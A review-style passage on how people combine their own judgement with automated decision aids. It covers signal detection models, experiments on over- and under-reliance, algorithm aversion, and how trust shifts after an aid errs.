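A person with a d′ of 1.5 is right about 77 per cent of the time when targets appear on half the trials and the person leans towards neither answer. An equally unbiased aid that is right 93 per cent of the time has a d′ of 2.95. The ideal combination of the two has a d′ of √(2.25 + 8.70), or about 3.3, which corresponds to 95 per cent accuracy. Even perfect weighting therefore improves on the aid alone by only two percentage points. Giving both judgements equal weight, which is much easier, would still produce about 94 per cent accuracy.

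A yes-or-no aid leaves less room for improvement because it conceals how strong its evidence was. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the ceiling for such aids and found that this formula comes close to it:

d′(team) ≈ √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)² − 0.3 × d′(person) × d′(aid))

For the same person and aid, this gives about 3.1. Both formulas assume independent errors, but a photograph that is hard for a person is often hard for a computer too, so real teams would probably gain even less.

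How should a person use a yes-or-no answer? The standard account is the contingent-criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin published in 1985. In signal detection theory, people answer "present" when their impression of the evidence passes some cutoff. In Robinson and Sorkin's model, they have two cutoffs and choose between them according to the aid's answer. After "present" they need less evidence to agree that a target is there, and after "absent" they need more. If misses and false alarms are equally serious, the ideal cutoff is

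c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′(person)

where p is the probability that a target is present, given the aid's answer. The formula comes from *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table*. A c of zero is neutral, and a negative c means a readiness to answer "present".

With the 93 per cent aid and targets on half the trials, p is .93 when the aid's answer is "present", and the ideal cutoff for our person is −1.72. They should agree with the aid unless their own evidence falls more than 1.72 standard deviations to the "absent" side of neutral. When the aid's answer is "absent", the cutoff is +1.72.

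Someone who used these cutoffs perfectly would overrule fewer than one in 100 of the aid's right answers and catch about one in six of its wrong ones. They would be right 93.5 per cent of the time, half a percentage point more often than if they had always copied the aid. An outcome-graded measure would still put their misuse at over 80 per cent, because they would repeat about five in six of the aid's mistakes.

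The value of p depends on how common targets are as well as on how good the aid is. Suppose an aid flags 93 per cent of bags that contain a weapon and 7 per cent of harmless ones, and that one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon. It will flag about 75 harmless bags for every weapon it finds, so a flag is right only about 1 per cent of the time. A screener should not believe that most flagged bags contain weapons, but may still be justified in opening every flagged bag because missing a weapon could do great harm.

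### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared how people actually used an aid with seven models of how they might combine its judgement with their own. In three experiments, participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in a square. Each of the square's 65,536 pixels had a 52 per cent chance of being the dominant colour.

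Participants did 100 scored trials alone and 100 with an aid they knew was right 93 per cent of the time. The aid's answer appeared for one second, followed by the image, which stayed on the screen until the participant responded. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was.

The seven models range from the ideal combination to tossing a coin. Each predicts a participant's d′ from their unaided performance and the quality of the aid. The right-hand column shows how far the predictions were from the observed d′ across all three experiments; positive numbers mean that people did worse than predicted.

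| Model | Rule for the final answer | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average both graded judgements, giving more weight to the better one | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Average both graded judgements equally | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Use the ideal cutoff after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answer "no" only if both would | +0.46 |
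| Best decides | Always follow whichever is more sensitive | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | In a disagreement, follow the aid 93 per cent of the time | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | In a disagreement, follow the aid half the time | −0.27 |

The aid raised participants' accuracy from about 84 or 85 per cent to about 90 per cent, but they would have reached 93 per cent by copying it without looking at the dots. This is disuse, and ignorance of how good the aid was is unlikely to explain much of it, because participants knew its reliability and received feedback on every trial.

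Probability matching predicted participants' sensitivity best, but they do not seem to have been doing it, because the aid's answers would then have swayed them much more. In the fitted contingent-criterion model, their average cutoffs were −0.54 after one answer and 0.60 after the other, only about half as far as the ideal values of −1.19 and 1.19. Although they relied on the aid too little, comparing their error rates when the aid was right and when it was wrong would still show apparent misuse.

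Another account fitted the data equally well, in which people make up their own minds and then, if they disagree with the aid, defer to it at random on a fixed proportion of trials. People who do this will overrule the aid just as often when they are unsure as when they are confident, whereas people who shift a cutoff will overrule it mainly when they are confident. Bartlett and McCarley favoured the cutoff account, partly because the other one fitted best if participants' rates of deference were spread evenly between never and always, with no common tendency.

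*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), a later study, suggests that people may do both. In its two experiments, participants judged numerical readings as signal or noise. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people shift their cutoff on some trials and use a strategy of partial deference on others. If so, a person may sometimes accept the aid's answer instead of weighing the evidence, which is over-reliance in Mosier and Skitka's sense, and still give the aid too little weight over the whole session.

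Participants also made no visible use of the numbers that showed the strength of the aid's evidence. The aid raised their d′ by 0.48 when it displayed these numbers and by 0.55 when it gave only a colour. Awarding or deducting five points on each trial made no clear difference either. Even a crude rule, such as following the aid when the number was high and otherwise trusting their own eyes, could have helped. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people ignored the numbers to save effort.

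The display format does not seem to have been the problem. In further experiments in Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), participants used the aid inefficiently whether it presented its evidence as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, or words combined with a spatial display.

### Why better aids are used less efficiently

How much people can lose by underusing an aid depends on how good the aid is. The next table applies the formulas for yes-or-no aids to a person with a d′ of 1.5, at the three levels of reliability that Bartlett and McCarley used in their later experiment. It assumes unbiased aids and equal numbers of targets and non-targets.

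| Aid's reliability | Aid's d′ | Ideal shift of the cutoff from neutral | Best d′ with the aid | d′ lost by ignoring the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.51 | 0.01 |
| 85 per cent | 2.07 | 1.16 | 2.37 | 0.87 |
| 96 per cent | 3.50 | 2.12 | 3.60 | 2.10 |

A person who ignores the 60 per cent aid does almost as well as possible. In the experiment, participants' use of that aid was close to ideal, and they used the aids less efficiently as the aids improved. This was because they tended to underuse every aid, which is nearly the right policy with a poor one, rather than because they judged the poor aid more shrewdly.

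*Leaving money on the table* extends this finding to the difficulty of the task. Its 127 participants did a detection task with and without an aid, and the researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty between groups. Performance with the aid fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, and the loss of accuracy was substantial. The formula for the ideal cutoff explains the effect of difficulty. If a harder task halves our person's d′ from 1.5 to 0.75, the ideal shift after an answer from the 93 per cent aid doubles, from 1.72 to about 3.45. The person should then hardly ever overrule the aid, and will fall further short of the ideal if they adjust only slightly more than before.

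This is compatible with evidence that aids help more when a task is hard. In the first experiment of *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 study in which people classified shapes, the aid improved participants' efficiency more on difficult trials. The gain was less apparent in a second experiment, which mixed trials with good aids, poor aids and no aid. The researchers compared efficiency with participants' unaided performance, not with the best they could have done with the aid, so people can gain more from an aid on a hard task and still leave more of its potential benefit unused.

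Psychologists knew before research on AI that people are reluctant to shift their cutoffs far enough, even when no machine is involved. They call this "sluggish beta", after the symbol for response bias, and have found it when targets become more or less common or the penalties for each kind of error change. Meyer and Kuchar's review of experiments with aids likewise found that people gave too little weight to valid aids, but also that they kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Those people were misusing the aid by any standard, since they would have done better to ignore it.

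People often underuse good aids, but not always. In one early experiment that Meyer and Kuchar describe, participants listened for a faint sound while a light indicated when it was likely to occur. When the light was highly reliable, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound and give more weight to the light, even though the sound alone was still the better guide.

Sluggish adjustment would also explain why Dzindolet's students relied on a mediocre aid about as much as on a good one. If people give every aid a moderate weight, they will follow useless aids too much and excellent ones too little. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that giving a poor aid too much weight can make people do worse than they would alone, and that giving a very good aid too little can make them do worse than the aid alone. The wrong weight does much less damage when the person and the aid are about equally sensitive.

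### Preferring the machine and still underusing it

People who give a computer's advice too little weight don't necessarily dislike advice from machines, because they may give the same advice from a person even less weight. That would be automation bias in the sense of a preference for automated advice, and people would make fewer mistakes with the computer's advice than with the person's.

Face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport check, offers a partial test. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reanalyses data from 101 participants. They first worked alone, then with a simulated facial recognition system that was right on 82 of 84 pairs. Their average accuracy rose from 76 to 85 per cent, still far below the system's 98.

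After the task, Carragher and colleagues asked participants whether they would choose help from a computer or a person if they did it again. The 50 who chose the computer had gained about 13 percentage points from the system, and the 51 who chose a person had gained about 6. If those who chose the computer had started from the overall average, they would have finished at around 89 per cent, so even they would have gained by following it more. Their preference for the computer may have been a result of doing well with it rather than a cause, since they were asked only after the task.

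The second experiment, with 160 people and a system that was right 95 per cent of the time, measured trust before as well as after the assisted trials. People who trusted the system more, relative to their confidence in themselves, improved more. But on average, participants were still less accurate than the system alone, whether or not they said they trusted it. A few reached 100 per cent, so it was possible to catch the system's errors without rejecting its correct answers. The result also holds for other materials. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed five earlier experiments in which people using a facial recognition system consistently did worse than the system would have done alone.

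There is some evidence that people work more efficiently with each other than with machines. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that people paired with an aid whose d′ was 3 fell much further short of their best possible performance than pairs of human collaborators did. This comparison alone doesn't show that people prefer human advice, because human collaborators may be able to discuss their doubts and are often closer to each other in ability. If two people are each right 70 per cent of the time and have only their yes-or-no answers to go on, they lose nothing by tossing a coin when they disagree. If one of them does the same with an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, that person will be right 80 per cent of the time, ten points less than the aid alone. This habit would therefore make human pairs look more efficient than human–machine teams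 even if people had no preference between the two.

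## Number sequences and numerical estimates

Besides signal detection, Prahl's claim includes one other kind of task, working out a numerical sequence. People doing this can study the earlier numbers and look for a rule, so they have more information than people who see a photograph for half a second. Experiments on numerical estimates, such as the number of people in a crowd, measure reliance more finely, because people can move part of the way towards the advice.

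### Predicting the next number

The number-sequence task comes from Kees van Dongen and Peter-Paul van Maanen of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, who later published *A framework for explaining reliance on decision aids* (2013). Van Maanen's *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams* (2010) describes an experiment in which 79 students did the task with a computer aid.

On each trial, a student predicted whether the next number would be 1, 2 or 3, using any pattern they had noticed in the earlier numbers. The aid then highlighted its prediction. The student gave a final answer, which didn't have to match either prediction, and then saw the correct number. Students did 40 practice trials and then two blocks of 100.

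The numbers followed a hidden cycle of five: 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. But the researchers had changed ten of every 100 numbers at random, because students would otherwise have found the cycle and stopped making mistakes. Even a student who knew the cycle would be wrong about one time in ten. Students did not suspect the random changes and assumed they had not quite found the pattern.

The aid's advice was right about 70 per cent of the time and came without reasons. The researchers produced the advice by introducing errors into the true sequence, so it was about as accurate on the random numbers as on the others. A program that actually looked for patterns could not have done this.

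The task is therefore much less demonstrable than its name suggests. Van Maanen's students could compare the aid's number with the pattern they suspected, but they couldn't show that either was right until the answer appeared. In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, they never had enough information to deduce the answer. Their task was closer to forecasting with very quick feedback, which is a problem for a claim that separates demonstrable tasks from forecasts.

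Van Maanen's experiment also compared the effects of showing advice early and late, which the soldier experiments did not do. Forty students made their own prediction before seeing the aid's, and 39 saw the aid's first. Students' final answers matched the aid's 72.5 per cent of the time in the first group and 72.2 per cent in the second, so showing the advice early did not make students follow it more overall. Among students who trusted themselves more than the aid, those who saw the advice first agreed with it 72 per cent of the time and the others 68 per cent, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .056).

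The timing of the advice did affect how accurate students thought they were. Those who predicted first estimated that they were right 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent for those who saw the advice first. The second group may have taken some credit for answers the aid had given them.

The students who predicted first estimated the aid's accuracy at about 63 per cent, which was too low but well above their estimate of their own accuracy. Yet when they and the aid disagreed, they followed the aid only 52 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. Van Maanen had predicted that students would rely on the aid less than their estimates alone would suggest. Based on those estimates, they would have followed the aid at least 30 per cent more often than they followed their own predictions. Even then, they would have relied on it too little, unless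 they could tell which of their own predictions were sound.

As in the dot experiments, people would have done slightly better by copying the aid. Van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen (2007), in *Closed-Loop Adaptive Decision Support Based on Automated Trust Assessment*, report that in an earlier experiment with the task, people's final answers were right 66 per cent of the time and the aid's 70 per cent.

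Some of this disuse seems to occur because the aid doesn't explain its answers. Students kept their own answers more often when they found their own reasoning easier to understand than the aid's. Those who felt less responsible for the outcome were also less willing to accept conflicting advice. In the soldier experiments, by contrast, some students cited a moral obligation to rely on themselves. People can evidently take responsibility either by doing the work alone or by making sure the answer is right.

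These results cannot show a preference for machines, because the experiment had no human advisor. The researchers had also told students that people and software were each right about 70 per cent of the time, to keep them from expecting too much of the computer. If people favour machines because they have high expectations of them, this version of the task removed much of the reason to do so.

### Advice that gets steadily worse

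De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) added the missing human advisor in *Almost Human*. In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar (a computer character with a human appearance) or a person, and the advice gradually became less reliable. The researchers wanted to settle whether people apply the same social rules to computers as to other people, as one theory holds, or respond to machines differently, as another holds. They proposed that the answer depends on anthropomorphism, the degree to which an advisor shows human characteristics.

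They report that trust in the more human-like advisors broke down less as the advice got worse. The difference between advisors was larger when participants faced more uncertainty, and it largely disappeared when the advisors behaved in human-like ways intended to repair trust.

The general claim depends on people following the computer more than the person at the start, and none of these three results shows that. A difference in resilience doesn't imply it either. If trust in the computer fell from 8 to 2 on a ten-point scale and trust in the person fell from 7 to 4, the person would have kept more trust, and the computer would have begun with an advantage. But the person would also have kept more if both had started at 7 and fallen to 2 and 4, with no initial preference. *Almost Human* is therefore good evidence that trust in a computer is more fragile, but its main results don't support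 the idea that people begin by favouring one.

Resilient trust is not always good, either. People ought to stop following an advisor that has become unreliable, and those who keep trusting a person whose advice has become useless are misusing that advice. In such a case, the people advised by the computer have judged their advisor better. Resilience helps only when the poor advice is temporary or when people would otherwise reject advice that is still worth having.

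The effect of uncertainty resembles Spain's finding with radar images, where the description of the system mattered most when the images were poor. The trust repair result suggests that human advisors have an advantage at least partly because of how they behave after a mistake. If a computer can win back trust by behaving similarly, being a machine can't explain the whole difference.

A later replication found a much smaller effect. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, asked 60 participants to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, participants guessed alone, received a recommendation, rated their trust and then made a final decision. Every participant worked with a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The recommendations' reliability fell in steps from 100 to 67.5 to 50 to 0 per cent. Some participants first watched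 a video introducing the four agents.

Trust declined differently for different agents, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence that it was resilient for any of them, including the human. This counts against the idea that human likeness reliably protects trust, although the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If the researchers divided the words evenly, each agent gave only six recommendations at each level of reliability. Participants also saw all four agents go from perfect to useless, so they may have learned to expect this decline in a way that someone who works with a single advisor could not.

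Earlier answers also help less in a vocabulary task than in a number sequence. Discovering part of a numerical pattern helps with the next prediction, but knowing one foreign word often reveals nothing about another. The experimenter can mark each answer right or wrong, but a participant who has never seen a word can't confirm its recommended meaning by thinking harder.

### Saying one thing and doing another

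Both of these studies are mainly about trust, and people's ratings of an advisor can differ from their use of its advice. In *More Human-Likeness, More Trust?* (2019), participants worked towards a joint goal with a computer, a virtual character or a human, and repeatedly decided whether to adopt their partner's advice. They reported more trust in the more human-like partners but adopted advice from all three to a similar extent. Only the quality of the advice affected whether they adopted it.

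The mismatch was different in the soldier experiments, where students said they favoured the machine but used its advice less than the person's. So people's ratings do not consistently favour machines or people, and they would not have predicted behaviour in either case.

One explanation is that a system's appearance gives people no information about when it will be right. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* presents the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model, which predicts for this reason that a humanoid appearance may raise people's trust ratings but won't help them use the advice more accurately. In a long cooperative task, participants can judge the advice by its results, and after a while they may not need to rely on the system's appearance.

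### Counting crowds

The best evidence that people prefer advice from machines on tasks with a right answer comes from three experiments that used photographs of crowds. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran them with about 1,500 online participants in total and reported them in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

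Each participant looked at ten photographs, estimated how many people each one showed, received advice and then gave a second estimate. The advice was attributed either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to "the average guess of 5000 other people", but the numbers were the same under both labels. The researchers paid a bonus to the most accurate fifth of participants.

Bogert (2021) points out in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* that most people give too much weight to their own opinions, so someone who rejects an algorithm's advice may be overconfident and would have rejected anyone's. Comparing an algorithm with a crowd removes this problem because both are outside sources. A crowd of 5,000 is also a stronger competitor to the algorithm than the single human advisor in the screening experiments, because people give more weight to advice from many people than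 from one.

However, the two labels were not quite equivalent. "Trained on 5000 images" suggests a system built for the task, while the 5,000 other people could be anybody. Part of the difference may reflect an assumption about skill, as with the "novice" and "expert" luggage screeners. Participants could not have known that both sources would give the same number, and it was reasonable for them to expect more from a specialised program.

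The researchers varied the difficulty by using five pictures of large crowds (hard) and five of small ones (easy), ranging from 15 to 5,000 people. Each easy picture was a lower corner of a hard one, enlarged to the same size, so the two showed similar scenes. Participants were less accurate, less confident and slower on the hard pictures, as intended.

The results below are weights of advice in percentage points, where 100 means adopting the advised answer in full. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

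| Experiment | Quality of the advice | Extra weight on the algorithm, easy pictures | Further extra weight, hard pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (530 people, one source each) | Always correct | 10.8 (5.8 to 15.8) | 3.6 (0.4 to 6.8) |
| 2 (514 people, both sources) | Always correct | 2.7 (−1.3 to 6.7) | 3.8 (0.2 to 7.4) |
| 3 | Correct half the time, otherwise double the true number | 5.9 (0.04 to 11.8) | 3.7 (0.4 to 7.1) |

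In the first experiment, participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice on both kinds of picture. In the second, each participant received five pieces of advice from each source. They still favoured the algorithm by 6.9 points overall, but their preference on easy pictures was too small to distinguish from zero.

People relied more on advice from either source when the pictures were harder. In the first experiment, difficulty increased the weight they gave the crowd's advice by about 13 points and the algorithm's by about 17, so most of the increase was a general response to difficulty and wasn't specific to algorithms.

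Bogert and colleagues describe the effect of difficulty on the preference as robust. The three estimates are very similar, although each only just excludes zero. However, Bogert and colleagues note that earlier studies had different results. Jennifer Logg and colleagues had found that difficulty made no difference to people's preference for algorithms, and a study of human forecasters had found that people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder.

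In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number, so moving towards it always made an answer more accurate. People who believed the advice came from an algorithm underused it slightly less than people who believed it came from a crowd. This is automation bias only in the sense of a preference for the algorithm, not over-reliance on it, and participants benefited from the preference.

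The third experiment tested whether the preference depended on the advice being perfect. When the advice was double the true number, participants gave the crowd's advice about 11 points less weight and the algorithm's advice more than 14 points less. They therefore penalised the algorithm slightly more for being wrong. Judging by the coefficients, this narrowed the algorithm's advantage but didn't reverse it.

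They also imply that participants caught bad advice mainly on the easy pictures. On these, people gave good advice clearly more weight than bad advice, but on the hard ones the difference almost disappeared. This makes sense because advice is easier to check on an easy picture. Someone who sees 15 people and receives the advice "30" can count heads and see that it is wrong, but counting is impractical when the picture shows 5,000 people and the advice is "10,000".

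Difficulty in these experiments thus depended partly on how well people could check the advice. If people favour a machine because they can't verify the answer themselves, the preference should be larger for big crowds, and it was. But people might also believe that a computer's advantage over human guessers grows with the size of the crowd, which would produce the same result even if checking played no part. The experiments can't separate these explanations because the pictures that were hard to check were also the ones where people would expect human guesses to be worst.

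Even the correct answers were less demonstrable than they sound, because they came from a dataset in which professionals had assessed the number of people in each picture. In *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, Bogert describes an old division of intellective tasks into three kinds: those whose answer is obvious once someone explains it, those whose correct answer is hard to demonstrate convincingly, and those for which expert agreement counts as the correct answer. Counting the people in a picture of 15 is a task of the first kind, but counting 5,000 is at best a task of the second kind and in practice one of the third.

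Over the ten pictures in the first experiment, participants who received algorithmic advice spent slightly less time per picture and were more confident in their first estimates than participants who received advice from the crowd, although the two groups had not differed on the first picture. Perhaps the participants with algorithmic advice put less effort into their own estimates because they expected a good answer to follow. That would be an early sign of over-reliance in Mosier and Skitka's sense, but the difference in time was small and only just significant (p = .045).

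Two decisions in the analysis affect how we can interpret the averages. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 14 people who had always adopted the advice completely or always ignored it. These are the most extreme cases of reliance and self-reliance, so knowing which label they had seen would be useful for studying automation bias. The published formula for the weight of advice uses absolute values, so someone who moved away from the advice would seem to have moved towards it. But the researchers probably kept the signs in practice, because they excluded scores below −1, which that formula can't produce.

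### How large the preference is and how long it lasts

These studies contain eight experiments that compare machine with human advice: three by de Visser and colleagues, one by Hapsari and colleagues, one with cooperative partners and three by Bogert and colleagues. Only the last three show people giving more weight to the machine's advice. All three come from one research group, use one kind of picture and draw participants from one online platform. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may be more comfortable with technology than the general public.

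The preference is modest. Suppose a participant first guesses that a crowd contains 600 people, and the advice is 1,000. An extra weight of 10.8 points, the largest value for easy pictures, would bring the second estimate about 43 people closer to the advice. The 2.7 points from the second experiment would bring it 11 people closer. If we pool the three estimates for difficulty, weighting each by its precision, hard pictures add about 3.7 points (confidence interval about 2 to 6), or another 15 people. Difficulty almost certainly affects the preference, but Bogert and colleagues somewhat overstate the effect when they describe it as "substantially more".

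How quickly the preference fades is much harder to establish. The third crowd experiment mixed good and bad advice together, so the penalty for bad advice shows how people treated an implausible number when they saw it, but doesn't measure how much less they trusted the algorithm on the next picture. The experiment also used only ten pictures, too few to show what happens after a hundred.

De Visser and colleagues measured how trust declined, but their advisors also became less reliable during the experiment. A participant who trusted the computer less at the end may have grown used to it, noticed its errors, or correctly concluded that it had got worse. To test whether a preference for machines wears off by itself, an experiment would have to keep the quality of the advice constant over a long series of questions and include a human advisor who made the same mistakes at the same points.

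## What people expect of machines and how an error changes it

The usual explanation for why people favour machines is that they expect machines to be accurate. It also predicts that this preference will be fragile, because people who see a machine make a mistake will lose faith in it faster than they would in a person. According to this explanation, people's beliefs about machines in general shape how well they expect a particular machine to perform. They compare that expected performance with their own, and with a human advisor's if they have one. The comparison determines how much they trust the machine, and their trust determines how far they rely on it. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a student with great faith in computers may still not rely on one because she trusts her own eyesight more.

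### Relative trust

The comparison with oneself is central to the framework that Dzindolet and colleagues built around the soldier experiments. They argue that how reliable people think an aid is does not by itself predict whether they will use it. What matters is the aid's "perceived utility", which in its simplest form is a difference:

perceived utility = perceived reliability of the aid − perceived reliability of oneself

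People distort this comparison by overestimating their own ability and, before they have any experience with an automated aid, often overestimating the aid's ability too. Dzindolet and colleagues call the second error a "bias toward automation", an expectation that machines will outperform people, and warn in a footnote against confusing it with Mosier and Skitka's "automation bias".

Before the soldier task, students predicted how many errors their aid would make. Their predictions amount to 93 per cent accuracy for a computer and 77 per cent for a previous participant, although the instructions had said the aid was not perfect. Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier researchers had found the opposite, that people expected little of automation at the start.

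If people rely on whichever source they think is better, an aid's errors can change how much they rely on it a lot or not at all. Suppose someone believes that she is right 80 per cent of the time and the aid 93 per cent. She will keep using the aid if a few mistakes lower her estimate of it to 85 per cent, but will stop if they lower it to 79 per cent.

An error can have little effect on how much people use automation. In a study by Lee and Moray that the framework draws on, participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could control each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation, and one subsystem failed periodically. Participants rarely changed which subsystems they controlled by hand, even after a failure, although the leading theory of the time predicted that trust would fall sharply after each failure and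 recover slowly. How much they used the automation depended on how they rated its ability relative to their own.

Reliance can also change while people's opinion of the machine stays the same. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their pay. In one study, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others faced stricter rules. The lenient rule made people more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 on a five-point scale, against 2.67 under the stricter rules) but not significantly more confident in the model's. Fewer of them chose the model.

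When advice can also come from another person, people may compare the machine with that person as well as with themselves. Someone who thinks that he is right 85 per cent of the time, a computer 80 per cent and a colleague 70 per cent prefers the computer to the colleague but may rely on neither. Logg, Minson and Moore (2017), in *Theory of Machine*, found that people followed the same advice more closely if they believed an algorithm, rather than a person, had produced it. In the version published in 2019, they report that this preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Dietvorst's participants likewise bet on the model more often when the alternative was another participant than when it was themselves, although these results come from separate experiments. Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore just be people's confidence in their own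 judgement.

### The perfect automation schema

*Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (Madhavan and Wiegmann, 2007) gives the fullest account of what people believe about machines. In its version of the perfect automation schema, people expect machines to be rigid, consistent and nearly faultless, and they expect other people to be fallible but adaptable. Prahl explains that an error should therefore reduce trust in a machine more than trust in a person, because it is more surprising and seems more likely to happen again. People assume that a program will keep doing whatever it was programmed to do, while a person can learn.

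Participants in research by Dietvorst and colleagues thought a statistical model was better than human forecasters at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice.

*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) applies the schema to ChatGPT. Many users trusted its output before they learned that it could invent references, and the paper suggests that people may assume a new system is perfect because they are thinking about what they could gain from it. The paper uses ChatGPT as an illustration and does not measure what those users expected.

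Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, developed a questionnaire to measure the schema. Its two scales covered high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation "either works perfectly or not at all" (*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*). In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust. The scales were only weakly related, and only all-or-none thinking predicted how much trust people lost after the aid made errors.

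This fits poorly with the idea that people lose trust because an error surprises them, since those who expected most of the aid should have been the most surprised. A calculation shows how all-or-none thinking can matter more. Suppose two people expect an aid to be right 94 per cent of the time. The first thinks that every aid makes occasional mistakes, and she is as sure of her estimate as if she had watched 100 cases. One error lowers it to 93 per cent. The second thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the aid is sound and right 99 per cent of the time, and a 10 per cent chance that it is defective and right only half the time. For him, one error raises the probability of a defect to about 85 per cent and lowers his estimate of the aid's accuracy to 57 per cent.

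Both people began with the same high expectation and reasoned correctly from what they believed, but they disagreed about what an error would mean.

*Trust in the Danger Zone*, on robots that assess threats, reports that all-or-none thinking was among the most robust predictors of lower trust in the robot. But a questionnaire about automation cannot show that people judge machines by a different standard from humans, because some of the same people may dismiss a colleague just as quickly. The evidence for a double standard has also become less consistent. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent research has contradicted the earlier support for the schema. In the malignant-cell experiment, for example, a failure reduced agreement with every kind of support agent about equally.

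### After the first visible error

In 2003, Dzindolet's group reported three more soldier-detection experiments in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students given this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more.

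An explanation of why an aid errs could work by changing how people interpret its errors. If students know that a contrast detector can mistake a shadow for a person, they can attribute a false report of a soldier in an empty clearing to that weakness rather than conclude that the program is broken. But they still wouldn't know how often the detector makes this mistake, so the explanation could just as easily make them trust a poor aid as a good one. A loss of trust in a machine after an error also doesn't show that people would have been more forgiving of a person.

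Dietvorst and colleagues compared reactions to both. In three of their five studies, participants used eight facts from MBA students' applications to predict how well each student had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. The statistical model had the same kind of information but was more accurate. People's average error was 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90 to 97 per cent larger in the airline task.

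Before choosing whether a model's or a human's forecasts would determine their pay, participants saw how the model's forecasts compared with the right answers, how the human's did, both or neither. In all four studies that varied what participants saw, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human. Among participants who saw both, the 83 per cent who had watched the model do better still chose it less often than people who had not seen its results, although this difference was not significant in the smaller airline study (p = .111).

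In most of these studies the human forecaster was the participant. People may forgive themselves more easily than they forgive others, so the results may not apply to human advisors. In the one study where the forecaster was someone else, seeing that person's errors reduced confidence in them from 3.11 to 2.79 on the five-point scale, while seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in it from 3.30 to 2.86. Confidence in the model fell slightly more even though its errors were smaller, but the double standard was weaker than in the studies where people judged themselves.

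The larger airline study, with 1,036 participants, also recorded what people expected. The table compares participants who had seen no forecasts with a separate group who had seen both their own results and the model's.

| Average belief | Had seen no forecasts | Had seen both | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the model would rank exactly right, out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| States they would rank exactly right themselves | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
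| Model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Their own average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Participants who had seen no forecasts greatly overestimated how often the model would be exactly right, but they made a similar mistake about themselves. Their estimates of average error were close to the truth, though slightly too pessimistic about the model. Participants who had watched the model perform overestimated its average error but estimated their own accurately. This fits a tendency that *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes: people underestimate imperfect aids, possibly because they had expected perfection.

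Even after seeing the errors, participants on average still thought the model was better than they were, by either measure. Experience roughly halved the number of exact forecasts they expected from the model and from themselves. Their choice of whether to bet on the model changed more clearly. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63 per cent of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had.

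Relative trust alone does not explain this, because people who think the machine is better should choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially after seeing the model perform. People seem to want the machine to be better by some margin before they choose it, and seeing it make errors may convince them that its advantage is too small. However, participants gave their expectations after making their choice and may have adjusted them to justify it.

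### When a machine replaces a person

Prahl uses expectancy violations theory to explain both the early preference for machines and the later penalty. Judee Burgoon and colleagues developed the theory from the 1970s onwards to explain how people interpret nonverbal behaviour. It holds that people have expectations about how others will behave, and that behaviour that violates them, for better or worse, affects people's judgments more than behaviour that conforms to them. When people expect a machine to be excellent, good advice only confirms their expectations, while bad advice seriously violates them. Bad advice from a person is a milder violation because people are known to make mistakes.

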